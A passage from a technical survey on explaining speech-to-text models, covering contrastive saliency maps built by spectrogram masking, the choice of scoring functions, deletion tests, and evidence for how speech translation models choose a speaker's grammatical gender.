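In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-2 100 times for a "horrible short story about a dog". The stories were negative on average, though some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average became positive, but many stories were still negative. "Horrible" therefore explains why the average was negative rather than positive, but not why any particular story was.

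How to combine the scores depends on the question. Averaging them works for the dog stories. For a prompt that produces toxic text 3% or 4% of the time, the relevant foil is a prompt that almost never does, so Goethals and colleagues use the share of toxic responses instead.

Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance but don't remove it. To explain why news articles generated from certain headlines leaned to the right, researchers took ten samples per prompt and accepted a word as an explanation if masking it left fewer than five right-leaning articles. Suppose a headline produces such articles 60% of the time, and masking a certain word doesn't change that rate. There is still about a 17% chance that fewer than five of the ten articles will lean right and the irrelevant word will pass as an explanation. The method tests every word in the headline, which gives this error more chances to occur.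 With 100 samples, the number the researchers used for toxicity, the chance for each such word would be below 2%.

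## Finding the sounds behind a speech-to-text choice

A speech-to-text model turns a recording into text in the same language (transcription) or another one (translation). In an example from *The Unheard Alternative*, a speaker says "I was curious about that, too", and a model translating this into Italian can render "curious" as the feminine "curiosa" or the masculine "curioso". The English words don't reveal the speaker's gender, so a model that writes "curiosa" may have relied on the speaker's voice. A contrastive explanation should show which sounds in the recording favored "curiosa" over "curioso".

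Most models of this kind have an *encoder*, which turns the recording into internal representations, and a *decoder*, which uses these and the text it has already written to choose each new token. The output is ordinary text, so the target and foil can be words, as in text translation. But the input is a continuous signal that isn't divided into words.

### Turning sound into a picture

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that trace the movement of the air. An explanation that scored each number separately would be unreadable, because a single number lacks context, as *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) points out.

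Most current models instead start from a *spectrogram*. To make one, a program cuts the recording into short, overlapping windows and measures how much energy each window has at different frequencies. The models in this section use 80 frequency bands and 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. Ten seconds of speech therefore become a picture about 1,000 points wide and 80 high, with time going from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. A vowel appears as a few bright horizontal stripes, called *formants*, at the frequencies where the speaker's mouth and throat resonate. An "s" appears as a patch of energy near the top.

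A spectrogram has no ready-made parts, like the words in a text, that a method could hide one at a time. A single point is too small, since the model can usually fill it in from its neighbors. The time span of each spoken word is a more natural unit, and *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* uses it to explain models that classify speech. But each span contains everything audible during the word, including the vowel, the pitch of the voice and any background noise. These can overlap in time and still occupy different frequencies, so a useful map needs to show both time and frequency.

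The output is also difficult to explain because its length varies and each word depends on the words before it, so each output word needs its own map instead of sharing one for the whole recording.

Even a detailed map can be hard to interpret. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a paper on detecting faked speech, notes that a heatmap shows where a model is sensitive but not what linguistic evidence it found there. A foil only partly solves this problem. If the map for "curiosa" rather than "curioso" highlights part of the word "I", a reader learns that something there favored the feminine, but still has to work out whether it was the pitch, a formant or something else.

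### Hiding patches at random

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, introduced the method on which the contrastive version builds. SPES stands for Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation, and it works as follows:

1. Divide the spectrogram into small patches of neighboring points with similar energy, using SLIC, an algorithm designed for photographs. Do this at three levels of detail.
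2. Hide each patch with a probability of 0.5 by setting its points to zero.
3. Run the model on what is left, keeping the words it has already written, and measure how much its probabilities for the next token have changed.
4. Repeat with 20,000 different random masks.
5. Give each point the average result of all the runs that hid it.

The number of patches grows with the length of the recording, so that patches stay about the same size. This number stops growing once recordings exceed 5 seconds for translation and 7.5 seconds for transcription, because 20,000 masks are too few to adequately cover the combinations of a larger number of patches.

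Each run hides about half of the picture, so its result reflects many patches at once, and only averaging over runs separates their effects. Suppose hiding one patch always changes the result by 0.4 and no other patch has any effect. The important patch then averages 0.4, while every other patch averages about 0.2, because half of the runs that hid it also hid the important one. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores on the same map, and SPES rescales each map to run from 0 to 1.

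In the third step, SPES measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $p(y)$ for the original probability of token $y$ and $q(y)$ for its probability after masking, this is

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A simpler measure would be the fall in the probability of the token that the model wrote. To compare the two, Fucci and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring points from English recordings, 5% at a time, and tracked the percentage of words that the model then got wrong, capped at 100. A better map makes errors rise sooner, which gives a larger area under the curve. The divergence scored 92.5 out of 100 and the simpler measure 87.4. Hiding single points instead of patches scored only 71.4. An older method, Bubble Noise, covers the recording in noise except for random "bubbles", and it scored 65.0, though with only 1,000 masks.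 SPES was still ahead when it had the same number.

The maps also agree with what phoneticians know about speech. Fucci and colleagues averaged the maps for 143 occurrences of the word "so" and 46 of "no". Scores for "so" were high at frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where an "s" has most of its energy, and scores for "no" peaked near 300 hertz, where the murmur of an "n" lies. The maps for punctuation marks were scattered, as one would expect, since punctuation isn't pronounced.

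The divergence can't isolate the contrast between a target and a foil, because it counts changes in every token, including unrelated ones. *The Unheard Alternative* therefore keeps the patches and masks but replaces the divergence with a score computed from the probabilities of two words, the target and the foil. These are whole-word probabilities, corrected for word endings as they were for "studentessa". The method divides each spectrogram into 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 patches, applies 20,000 random masks, and computes the score after each one. As in SPES, the map shows each patch's average score.

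### Reading the explanation off the attention weights

These runs take a long time, and speech models already compute something that resembles a map. Before choosing each token, the decoder assigns a weight to every moment in the encoder's output and draws more on moments with larger weights. Programmers often use these weights, called *cross-attention*, to work out when a speaker said each word.

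Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared cross-attention weights with SPES maps. The weights were far faster to compute. Their smallest model transcribed the test recordings and produced the weights in about two and a half minutes, while SPES took about 27 hours. For their largest model, SPES took between six and eight days.

When the cross-attention weights were averaged over the model's layers, their correlation with the SPES maps was between 0.49 and 0.63 for the two larger models. Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about half of what matters in the input, but a correlation doesn't measure a share. Their deletion test is easier to interpret. On the scale from 0 to 100, cross-attention scored 41.2 and the full SPES maps scored 91.3. SPES maps reduced to the time dimension scored 52.9, so most of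 the gap comes from the missing frequencies.

Cross-attention has a more basic defect for contrastive explanations. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* that a model computes its attention weights before it emits the token, so all the candidate tokens share them. When the model chooses between "curiosa" and "curioso", both have the same weights, so subtracting one set from the other gives zero.

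### Three ways to score a masking

Let $p_t$ and $p_f$ be the probabilities of the target and the foil for the full recording, and $q_t$ and $q_f$ their probabilities after masking. The *base score* ignores the foil:

$$S_B=p_t-q_t$$

The *difference score* subtracts the foil's fall from the target's:

$$S_D=(p_t-q_t)-(p_f-q_f)$$

The *relative score* $S_R$, which Jacovi and colleagues used for biographies, is the fall in the target's share of the two probabilities, $p_t/(p_t+p_f)$.

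Suppose a model gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.90 and "curioso" 0.001. Masking A hides most of the sound of the word "curious", so the model can no longer tell what the speaker said, and both probabilities fall to about a third of what they were. Masking B hides sounds that distinguish a woman's voice from a man's, and much of the probability moves from "curiosa" to "curioso". (The numbers are invented.)

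| | Full recording | Masking A | Masking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "curiosa" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "curioso" | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.30 |
| Ratio of the two | 900 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Base score | | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Difference score | | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Relative score | | −0.0001 | 0.33 |
| Fall in the log of the ratio | | −0.11 | 6.11 |

The difference score is about 0.60 for both masks, although only masking B affects the choice of gender. Masking A also cuts the foil's probability by two thirds, but two thirds of 0.001 is far too little to offset the target's fall of 0.60. The subtraction is supposed to cancel effects common to both words, but it can't when one word is 900 times as probable as the other. *The Unheard Alternative* says that the difference score is then nearly the same as the base score. This holds only if the foil also stays improbable after masking,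 which it does under A but not under B.

The relative score separates the two maskings because it depends only on the ratio of the probabilities. Write $d=\log(p_t/p_f)$ for the full recording and $\tilde d=\log(q_t/q_f)$ after masking. For single tokens, these are logit differences, and the earlier formula for dentist's share against surgeon gives

$$S_R=\sigma(d)-\sigma(\tilde d),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

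The *sigmoid* function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the example, $d$ is 6.80. It rises to 6.91 under masking A and falls to 0.69 under masking B. The sigmoids of these three numbers, 0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.667, produce the relative scores in the table.

The last row shows that subtracting $\tilde d$ from $d$ without the sigmoid also distinguishes A from B, so the fault comes from subtracting *probabilities* specifically. *The Unheard Alternative* credits the difference score to Yin and Neubig, but they explained the difference between two logits, which doesn't have this fault. The difference score's poor results on speech are therefore not evidence against their maps.

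The choice between the relative score and a plain difference of logits is less clear. Cutting the ratio from 900 to 100 lowers $d$ by 2.2, and so does cutting it from 3 to 1/3, but the relative score is 0.009 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. The relative score therefore favors maskings that bring the foil level with the target or put it ahead, which helps in finding what would reverse the choice. A difference of logits would give more weight to evidence that is plentiful but individually weak. *The Unheard Alternative* tests the relative score only against the difference of probabilities, so whether the relative score or the difference of logits works better for speech remains open.

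Unlike the base score, the ratio and the relative score don't show whether the model is likely to write either word. Suppose a third masking leaves "curiosa" with a probability of 0.00002 and "curioso" with 0.00001. The ratio is again 2 and the relative score 0.33, as under masking B, although the model would now write neither word. Since each mask hides about half of the recording, such cases could be common among the 20,000 runs. A map made with the relative score therefore needs a test of whether the model still writes one of the two words when the highlighted sounds are missing.

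### Coverage and flip rate

*The Unheard Alternative* uses a deletion test with two measures. The researchers delete the highest-scoring points of a map, a little more at each step, and have the model translate what remains. *Coverage* is the percentage of cases in which the translation still contains either the target or the foil. The *flip rate* is the percentage of those cases in which the translation contains the foil.

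Suppose a model wrote feminine forms for 100 recordings. After the deletion, it writes the feminine form for 15 of them, the masculine form for 35, and something else for 50. Coverage is 50%, and the flip rate is 70% because 35 of the 50 covered cases switched to the masculine form. Only 35% of the original translations changed gender.

Coverage and flip rate are both needed because a model that writes freely can produce a synonym, a different sentence or nonsense when its input is damaged. A map that highlighted background noise would have excellent coverage, because deleting noise leaves the translation intact, but no flips. A map that highlighted the whole word "curious" might ruin most cases and still have a high flip rate among the few that remain. A good contrastive map should keep coverage high and flip many of the covered cases, since deleting the right sounds changes the word's gender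 but not its meaning.

### Results for words about the speaker

The researchers tested their maps on MuST-SHE, a collection of English talks with translations into French, Italian and Spanish. Annotators marked words that are neutral in English but need a gender in the translation, and supplied the wrong-gender form of each, so every example came with a target and a foil. The test used words that refer to the speaker. The main results are for 975 French words and a translation model with a Transformer encoder.

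The difference score produced nearly the same maps as the base score, which uses no foil. Their correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.33 between the relative-score and base-score maps. Deleting the 2% of points that the difference score ranked highest reduced coverage to below 20%, so the score had mostly found sounds the model needed to write the word at all. With the relative score, coverage was still above 30% after the researchers deleted the top 20%.

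Deleting the top 5% by relative score changed more than 70% of the covered feminine forms to masculine. Masculine forms were harder to change, and their flip rate leveled off at about 30%.

The researchers repeated the test with other languages and with Conformers, models whose encoders combine attention with a component for short-range patterns.

| Model | Language | Points deleted | Feminine forms that flip | Masculine forms that flip |
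|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | French | 5% | Over 70% | Levels off at about 30% |
| Transformer | Italian, Spanish | 5% | Over 60% | Never far above 40% |
| Conformers | French, Italian, Spanish | 10% | 30–60% | 30–60% |
| Larger Conformer | Spanish | 10% | About 50% | Just over 40% |

The relative score kept coverage higher than the difference score in every case. Across the models and languages, its maps correlated with the base-score maps at 0.29 to 0.43, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the difference score's maps. The difference score's failure is therefore not limited to French or to one model.

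These correlations show that adding a foil changes the map little with the difference score and a lot with the relative score. The deletion test is needed to tell whether that change is an improvement. The correlations also don't compare the relative score with the best available map without a foil, because they use the base score, a simple measure that did worse than the divergence in the tests of SPES.

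### Whether any damage would do the same

*The Unheard Alternative* concludes that the maps precisely locate the sounds that drive the choice of gender. The flip rates support this only if deleting *other* sounds would have flipped fewer words. The researchers suggest that the model may default to the masculine and choose the feminine only when there is strong evidence for it. That would explain why masculine forms rarely flip. But it would also make feminine forms easy to flip, because anything that weakens the evidence from the voice would make the model revert to the masculine.

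The obvious check is to delete the same number of points at random and count the flips. Neither *The Unheard Alternative* nor the same group's follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), reports this control. In the follow-up, the group says that when deleting the highlighted points flips a word, there is a "guarantee" that those points helped cause the choice. This is true only in the sense that the deletion changed the output. It doesn't show that those points mattered more than others would have.

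The follow-up does contain figures that allow a rough test of whether deletion merely weakened the audio. Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so that the decoder had to predict each word from the earlier ones alone. The decoder's predictions in this condition are called the model's *internal language model*. It favoured the masculine for 119 of the 152 French words that the Transformer had made feminine, and the feminine for only 8 of the 203 that the Transformer had made masculine. If deletion only weakened the audio, the model should drift towards these preferences.

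The table compares them with the share of all words, covered or not, that Conti and colleagues could flip by deleting 1% to 20% of the points.

| Language | Feminine forms: internal language model prefers masculine | Feminine forms: deletion flips | Masculine forms: internal language model prefers feminine | Masculine forms: deletion flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 78% | 67% | 4% | 25% |
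| Italian | 70% | 52% | 5% | 21% |
| Spanish | 74% | 61% | 7% | 19% |

The feminine flips are no more frequent than expected if the model could no longer use the audio, so by themselves they can't show that the maps found the right sounds. However, using the maps to delete at most a fifth of the picture was enough to produce this effect.

Flips from masculine to feminine are rarer but better evidence. They are roughly three to six times as common as the internal language model's preferences would produce, and they go against the masculine default. Damage alone shouldn't cause them, so in these cases the deleted points probably contained evidence for a masculine voice.

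The Conformers show a weaker version of the same pattern. Their internal language models gave the masculine a higher probability for about half of the feminine forms, and the feminine a higher probability for about a quarter of the masculine ones. Deletion flipped 45% to 51% of the feminine forms and 34% to 41% of the masculine ones.

The comparison has limits. Removing all the audio differs from removing part of it, and in the deletion test the model writes a new translation, so the words before the gendered one may also change. A word also counts as flipped if its gender changes at any deletion level up to 20%, which gives each word several chances to flip by accident.

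The maps might well look good compared with random deletion. When Fucci and colleagues tuned SPES, masks that hid 30% of the patches at random gave slightly worse maps than masks that hid half. They suggest that the lighter masking disrupts the model too little. Deleting 5% of the points at random might therefore flip almost none of the model's choices, which would make it too easy a control. A harder control would delete equally compact regions elsewhere in the recording, such as those over other words by the same speaker.

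Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the MLLM Hear?*, use another kind of control for models that describe sounds in words. If a caption mentions a dog and a siren, they delete the sounds that their map assigns to the dog and check whether the words for the dog lose more probability than the words for the siren. They also have the model write a new caption and check whether it still mentions the dog. For "curiosa", one could similarly delete the highlighted sounds and measure a second contrast in the same sentence, such as singular against plural. If the grammatical number changed as readily as the gender, the deletion would have done general damage rather than removed evidence about the speaker.

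### What zeros put in place of the sound

The scores and the deletion test both depend on what replaces the hidden sound. The models first rescale each recording so that its average energy is zero. Setting a patch to zero therefore fills it with average energy rather than silence, which removes sound from a loud vowel but adds sound to a pause.

Fucci and colleagues defend the choice by noting that they trained their models with SpecAugment, a standard technique that sets parts of the training spectrograms to zero so that a model learns to cope with gaps. Because the models were trained on inputs containing zeros, zeros are less likely to cause strange outputs than, say, a burst of noise. The larger Conformer in *The Unheard Alternative* was trained the same way.

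This answers only part of the objection, because SpecAugment usually hides whole stretches of time or whole bands of frequency, while a SPES mask hides about half of the spectrogram in thousands of small, irregular patches. Those patches may still be unusual input for a model trained with SpecAugment. The risk is greater in the random runs that produce the map than in the deletion test, which hides far less.

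The same problem arises in models that process video and sound together. Cascone and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence when studying such models, and they note that the effect of removing an input depends on what replaces it. The model may also compensate by relying more on its other inputs, so the drop in a word's probability can understate how much the model had relied on the sound.

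The choice of replacement also affects what the map explains, as it does when "Oral and Maxillofacial" is replaced by a blank or by "Cardiothoracic". Replacing a sound with average energy only removes evidence about the voice, while replacing it with the same sound from a man's voice would add evidence for the masculine. Repeating the deletion test with a second replacement would show how much the results depend on using zeros.

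### Homophones, recognition errors and newer models

*The Unheard Alternative* tests only gender, but it lists other choices that the method could explain, including the choice between homophones (words that sound the same, such as "plain" and "plane"). *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) studies how speech models, including three sizes of OpenAI's Whisper, use context to tell homophones apart, but it does not use contrastive maps of the recording.

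Homophones would make a good test of the maps because we know part of the right answer in advance. The sound of the word supports "plain" and "plane" equally, so hiding it should leave the ratio of their probabilities roughly unchanged, and its relative score should be low. The evidence for one spelling over the other must come from other words, either in the recording or in the text the model has already written. A contrastive map that highlighted the homophone would probably be wrong. For gender, nobody knows beforehand which sounds a model relies on.

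Contrastive explanations are also well suited to recognition errors, with the wrong word as the target and the word the speaker actually said as the foil. *Listening with Attention* (2026) maps output words to moments in the recording for Whisper and for Canary-Qwen, a speech model that includes a language model. For words that the models had misrecognized or hallucinated, the maps tended to be diffuse or to highlight the wrong moment. Such maps can warn a user that a word has little support in the audio, but they have no foil, so they don't explain why the model chose the wrong word over the right one. A contrastive map could show whether a particular sound favored the error, or whether the recording hardly distinguished the two words and the decoder's language prior determined the choice.

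Many newer systems attach an audio encoder to a large language model. Conti and colleagues leave these systems out, as do Papi and colleagues, partly because the systems' developers seldom disclose the training data. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone and colleagues do apply a contrastive analysis to nine models that process both video and sound. They split a token's logit into contributions from the video, the audio, the prompt and the text written so far, plus terms that belong to none of them. They then split the difference in logit between the chosen token and the runner-up in the same way.

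For one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the audio contributed most to this lead for 19% of the words that named a sound, such as "crying", but for only 3% of the words that named its source, such as "baby". Because the contrast uses logits, it doesn't have the difference score's flaw. But it shows only which kind of input favored a word, not which part of the recording did. Even the kind of input is identified only approximately, since the model's representation of a video frame may already contain information from the soundtrack.

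The method in *What Did the MLLM Hear?* comes closer to a contrastive map of the recording for such models. It removes one of ten frequency bands at a time and measures the fall in the target's probability, which is the base score. It then multiplies this frequency profile by a profile over time, obtained by applying the model's last layer to the representation of each moment of sound. This takes ten extra runs instead of 20,000, but the product can't represent a word whose evidence lies at different frequencies at different moments. Cascone and colleagues don't use a foil, but adding a single-token foil would need no further runs, as with erasure for text.

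## How speech translation models choose a speaker's grammatical gender

The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation usually does. A woman says "diventata" for "become" and a man says "diventato", so a translation model has to choose between them. For one recording that Conti and colleagues examined, a small Transformer model chose "diventata" and gave it 99% of the two forms' combined probability.

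The model might have chosen "diventata" because that form was more common in its training data, because the words the decoder had already produced made a feminine word more likely, or because of something in the speaker's voice. Conti and colleagues tested these possibilities in turn on translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian.

### Pairs that differ only in gender

The recordings are excerpts of TED talks from MuST-SHE, a collection the same group had used to test its maps. Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues built MuST-SHE to measure gender bias in speech translation (*Gender in Danger?*, 2020). They searched a larger collection of talks, MuST-C, for English sentences with a gender-neutral word that needs a masculine or feminine form in French or Italian, and checked the results by hand. The first release had just over 1,000 recordings for each language, from 273 speakers,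 and a Spanish part followed.

The recordings fall into two groups. In one, only the voice can indicate the speaker's gender, as in "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", which could be "nata e cresciuta" or "nato e cresciuto" in Italian. In the other, a word such as "she" or "mom" gives the gender of the person described. Some evaluations cover only the second kind of evidence. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 speech translation systems and tested their gender choices with WinoST, which can't show whether a system uses the voice because the evidence is in the words.

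Each correct translation in MuST-SHE comes with a copy in which only the gendered words are changed to the other gender. Two linguists wrote the copies independently. Their versions differed about 11% of the time, always because of oversights, which they then corrected. Bentivogli and colleagues used the copies to count how often a system wrote the wrong gender. In a contrastive explanation, the copies supply the foil. "Diventata" and "diventato" have the same meaning, tense and number, so the evidence that leads a model to choose one over the other should concern only gender.

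The first results on MuST-SHE suggested that the speaker's voice affects the choice of gender. Bentivogli and colleagues compared a direct model with a *cascade*, which transcribes the recording and then translates the transcript, so the translation step never receives the voice. Where the Italian needed a feminine form for the speaker, the cascade wrote the feminine for 16% of the words and the masculine for 35%. The direct model wrote each form for about 27% of the words. Its translations were worse than the cascade's overall, so its advantage on these words probably came from the audio.

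Conti and colleagues used only words that refer to the speaker and for which the model had written one of the two annotated forms, so the target was always the model's own output. They also left out articles, which occur too often to match reliably. Between 309 and 453 words remained per language, depending on the model.

They studied the two types of model they had tested their maps on earlier. The Transformer used the correct gender for 77% to 81% of the words about women and 91% to 94% of those about men. The Conformers were correct for only 39% to 50% of the words about women and 73% to 77% of those about men. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) points out that a system scoring below 50% writes the wrong gender more often than the right one. The Spanish Conformer wrote the feminine for 39% of the words about women and 23% of those about men, so the speaker's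 gender made only a modest difference to its choices.

### Word counts in the training data

People often attribute gender bias to imbalances in the training data. To test this, Conti and colleagues chose models trained only on MuST-C, a public dataset, and counted how often each gendered form occurred in it. The masculine "diventato" made up 57% of the combined occurrences of "diventato" and the feminine "diventata". Across all the words studied, the masculine form averaged 68% to 71%.

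When the Transformer produced a feminine form, that form was rarer than the word's masculine form in 86% to 92% of cases. A model that always chose the more common form of each word would seldom have produced a feminine one. Conti and colleagues conclude that the model learned that masculine forms are more common in general, not which form is more common for each word.

The percentage is less striking than it looks because most of these words are rarer in the feminine. A better test, using the same counts, is to compare the words the model made feminine with those it made masculine.

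| Language | Masculine form commoner in training, among words the Transformer made feminine | Masculine form commoner in training, among words it made masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88% | 91% |
| French | 86% | 92% |
| Italian | 92% | 94% |

If the counts for individual words had driven the choice, the second percentage would be much higher than the first. The two percentages are close in all three languages, which supports the conclusion more strongly than the 86% to 92% alone.

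However, the counts include every occurrence of a form, whoever or whatever it describes. In the Spanish "me han formado" ("they have formed me"), the participle ends in "-o" even if the speaker is a woman, so some apparently masculine forms don't describe men. The comparison also leaves out how much more common one form is than the other, so it could miss a weak influence.

### What the decoder expects without the recording

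The decoder's internal language model may have its own bias toward one gender, learned from all the training sentences together. To test this, Conti and colleagues set the encoder's output to zero and computed the masculine form's share of the combined probability of the masculine and feminine forms.

For "diventata", the masculine share was 0.85 without the recording and about 0.01 with it. The masculine form, "diventato", was more common in the training data, and the decoder also gave it a higher probability without the recording, so the recording must have reversed the choice. The table gives the average masculine shares.

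| | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without audio, all words | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Words the full Transformer made feminine | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Words the full Transformer made masculine | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Conformers without audio, all words | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Words the full Conformers made feminine | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Words the full Conformers made masculine | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

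Without audio, the Transformer favoured masculine forms even for words it had translated as feminine with audio. The Conformers had a weaker preference, but it was more closely related to their output with audio. The correlation between the masculine share without audio and the share with audio was 0.62 to 0.65 for the Conformers and 0.38 to 0.47 for the Transformer. The Conformers, which were less accurate, therefore seem to have relied more on this preference and less on the recording.

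These averages don't measure only how the decoder assigns gender to unknown speakers, because words already written, such as "la classica", may reflect the speaker's voice. This may partly explain why the masculine share is lower for words that the full model made feminine. If so, the averages understate how strongly the decoder would favor the masculine with no information about the speaker.

### Pitch and formants

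Conti and colleagues used random masking and the relative score to make contrastive maps showing which parts of the recording had favored "diventata". They then hid the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of each spectrogram, which changed the gender of 37% to 47% of the words, depending on the language and model. For "diventata", hiding 2% was enough. The hidden points were concentrated at a few moments but covered most of the frequency range.

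Earlier researchers had assumed that models recognize a speaker's gender mainly by pitch. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and this rate, the *fundamental frequency*, tends to be higher in women. Formants come from the resonances of the throat and mouth. The two lowest largely determine which vowel a listener hears, but they also vary with the size and shape of the speaker's vocal tract, so a woman's formants are usually higher than a man's for the same vowel.

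For the words whose gender had flipped, Conti and colleagues took the highest score at each frequency and averaged these scores over the words. The averages peaked at about 500–900 and 1,200–1,600 hertz for masculine words, and at about 800–1,100 and 1,400–1,800 hertz for feminine words. These ranges roughly match the first two formants of English vowels in men's and women's voices. Scores were lower in the pitch range, from 80 to 350 hertz. The Conformers' maps had the same pattern.

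The match suggests that the models were sensitive to sound around the formants, but they may not have used the formants to recognize gender. Most of a vowel's energy is near its formants, so hiding those frequencies removes more of the sound than hiding others. A map for an unrelated contrast, such as singular versus plural, might have peaks in the same places. Conti and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a map.

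Pitch can also affect frequencies outside the pitch range. A voice with a fundamental frequency of 200 hertz also has energy at 400, 600, 800 hertz and so on, and the spacing between these frequencies depends on the pitch. Some of the evidence that appears to come from formants could therefore come from pitch.

Conti and colleagues acknowledge that pitch may play a part. In 99.9% of the Transformer's flipped cases, the hidden points included at least one in the pitch range. This is weak evidence either way, because hiding many frequencies will almost always hide such a point. They also suggest that changing only the pitch of a recording would not be enough to remove gender bias. One could test this directly by changing a speaker's pitch without moving the formants, then moving the formants without changing the pitch, and counting how often the translation changes gender.

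### The role of "I"

The same maps also show when the important sounds occurred. Conti and colleagues used a program called Gentle to find the start and end of each English word, then gave each word the highest score within its time span. The highest-scoring word was often "I" or another first-person word, such as "I'm", "my" or "myself". The table shows how often this happened.

| Model | Cases | Spanish | French | Italian |
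|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Flipped | 45.2% | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Transformer | All | 32.5% | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Conformers | Flipped | 18.3% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| Conformers | All | 14.3% | 12.1% | 20.1% |

Conti and colleagues explain this by *coreference*, the relation between expressions that refer to the same person. In "She said she was a student", a text translation model can use "she" to choose a feminine translation of "student". The word "I" has no gender, but in a recording it is spoken in a particular voice. On their account, the model links "become" to "I" and takes the gender from how "I" sounds.

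This would explain why the model doesn't just use the clearest part of the recording. "I" identifies the person whose gender the translation needs, which matters when a sentence also mentions other people. The Transformer's maps highlighted self-referring words more often than the Conformers' maps did, and the Transformer also chose the right gender more often. We would expect this if the link helps, but the models also differ in other ways. For example, the Transformer translates into several languages, while each Conformer translates into one.

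Conti and colleagues report that self-referring words rank first more often in the flipped cases than overall, and take this as evidence that these words helped cause the choice. The difference is clear for the Transformer but slightly reversed for the Italian Conformer, which makes the explanation less certain.

Keeping only the flipped cases also leaves out more than half of the words. For the Transformer, roughly two thirds or more of the flipped words were originally feminine, and damaging the audio could by itself have made many of those revert to the masculine. But selecting flipped cases can't have produced the whole pattern, because self-referring words also ranked first in 33% to 42% of all the Transformer's cases, including those that didn't flip.

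The word boundaries are also imprecise. "Was", "and" and "when" often had the top score, and Conti and colleagues found that they usually stood next to "I", as in "when I" or "I was". They infer that the true figures for "I" are even higher. But because "I" is short, a slightly misplaced boundary could also give it the score of a neighboring word. Sometimes the top word was the one whose translation needed a gender, such as "grew" for the Italian "cresciuta", and coreference isn't needed to explain those cases.

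"I" might also score highly because English speakers often begin a sentence with it. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, found that the speaker's gender was easiest to recover from the early part of the encoder's output. Comparing "I" with other words at the same position, or using sentences in which "I" comes late, would separate the two explanations.

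Another problem is that hiding "I" removes both the word and the speaker's voice saying it. Without the word, the model may be unable to detect that the sentence is about the speaker, and may default to the masculine for that reason. To test whether the voice in "I" matters, researchers could replace only that word with a recording of a man saying it and leave the rest of the sentence in the woman's voice. If "diventata" then became "diventato", this would be much stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism.

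The finding about "I" may also partly explain the finding about formants. "I" begins with an open vowel, similar to the one in "father", whose first two formants are close to the peaks in the maps. If the model relied on "I" for any reason, an average over many maps would tend to peak at that vowel's formants. So the two results don't independently support the claim that the model recognizes gender by formants.

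### Evidence that is present and evidence that is used

Researchers usually study gender in speech models by training a probe to predict the speaker's gender from the model's internal representations. Fucci and colleagues trained one on the same Transformer. It correctly classified about 99% of the recordings by women and 87% to 94% of those by men. Yet the Transformer used masculine forms for between a fifth and a quarter of the words about women.

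In the sentence "As a researcher, a professor and a new parent", the Transformer translated "researcher" as the feminine "ricercatrice" but "professor" as the masculine "professore". Fucci and colleagues suggest that stereotypes about professions sometimes override the speaker's voice. The model used the masculine for a speaker whom the probe had recognized as a woman 33 times each in Spanish and French and 38 times in Italian. It used the feminine for a speaker whom the probe had recognized as a man no more than four times in any language.

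*Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that grade translations can encode the speaker's gender without reliably using it. The models graded correct and gender-swapped translations from MuST-SHE. A probe could accurately recover the speaker's gender from the models based on Whisper and Qwen2.5-Omni, but neither reliably graded the correct translation higher. The Whisper-based model did so only 51% to 53% of the time.

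A high score on a contrastive map is evidence that the model used a particular sound, and the map also shows where that sound occurred. However, a map made by hiding sounds can't show, as the probe did for "professore", that information about gender survived inside the model but went unused. For that word, the probe shows that the feminine evidence was available, and a map with "professoressa" as the foil could show whether the sound of "professor" counted towards the masculine.

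Comparing probing results across models gives indirect evidence that models use the gender information a probe finds. Fucci and colleagues found that the better a probe could recover gender, the more accurately the model translated it, with an almost perfect fit ($R^2 = 0.99$). But they compared only three models, each in three languages, and such models differ in many ways besides how they represent gender.

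### Newer models

Conti and colleagues studied a Transformer with 72 million parameters, whose translations are well below the current standard. Fucci and colleagues tested two newer models, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, which join a speech encoder to a text translation model through an *adapter*. The adapter converts the representation of the sound into one that the text model can use.

The adapters removed much of the information about gender. For ZeroSwot, the probe's average score fell from 90 out of 100 before the adapter to 61 after it. For SeamlessM4T, it fell from 68 to 54, close to guessing. A model that has lost this information can't use it to choose a feminine form such as "diventata". Although both models translated better overall than the Transformer, SeamlessM4T wrote the correct form for only 14% of the words about women and ZeroSwot for 51%, compared with 79% for the Transformer.

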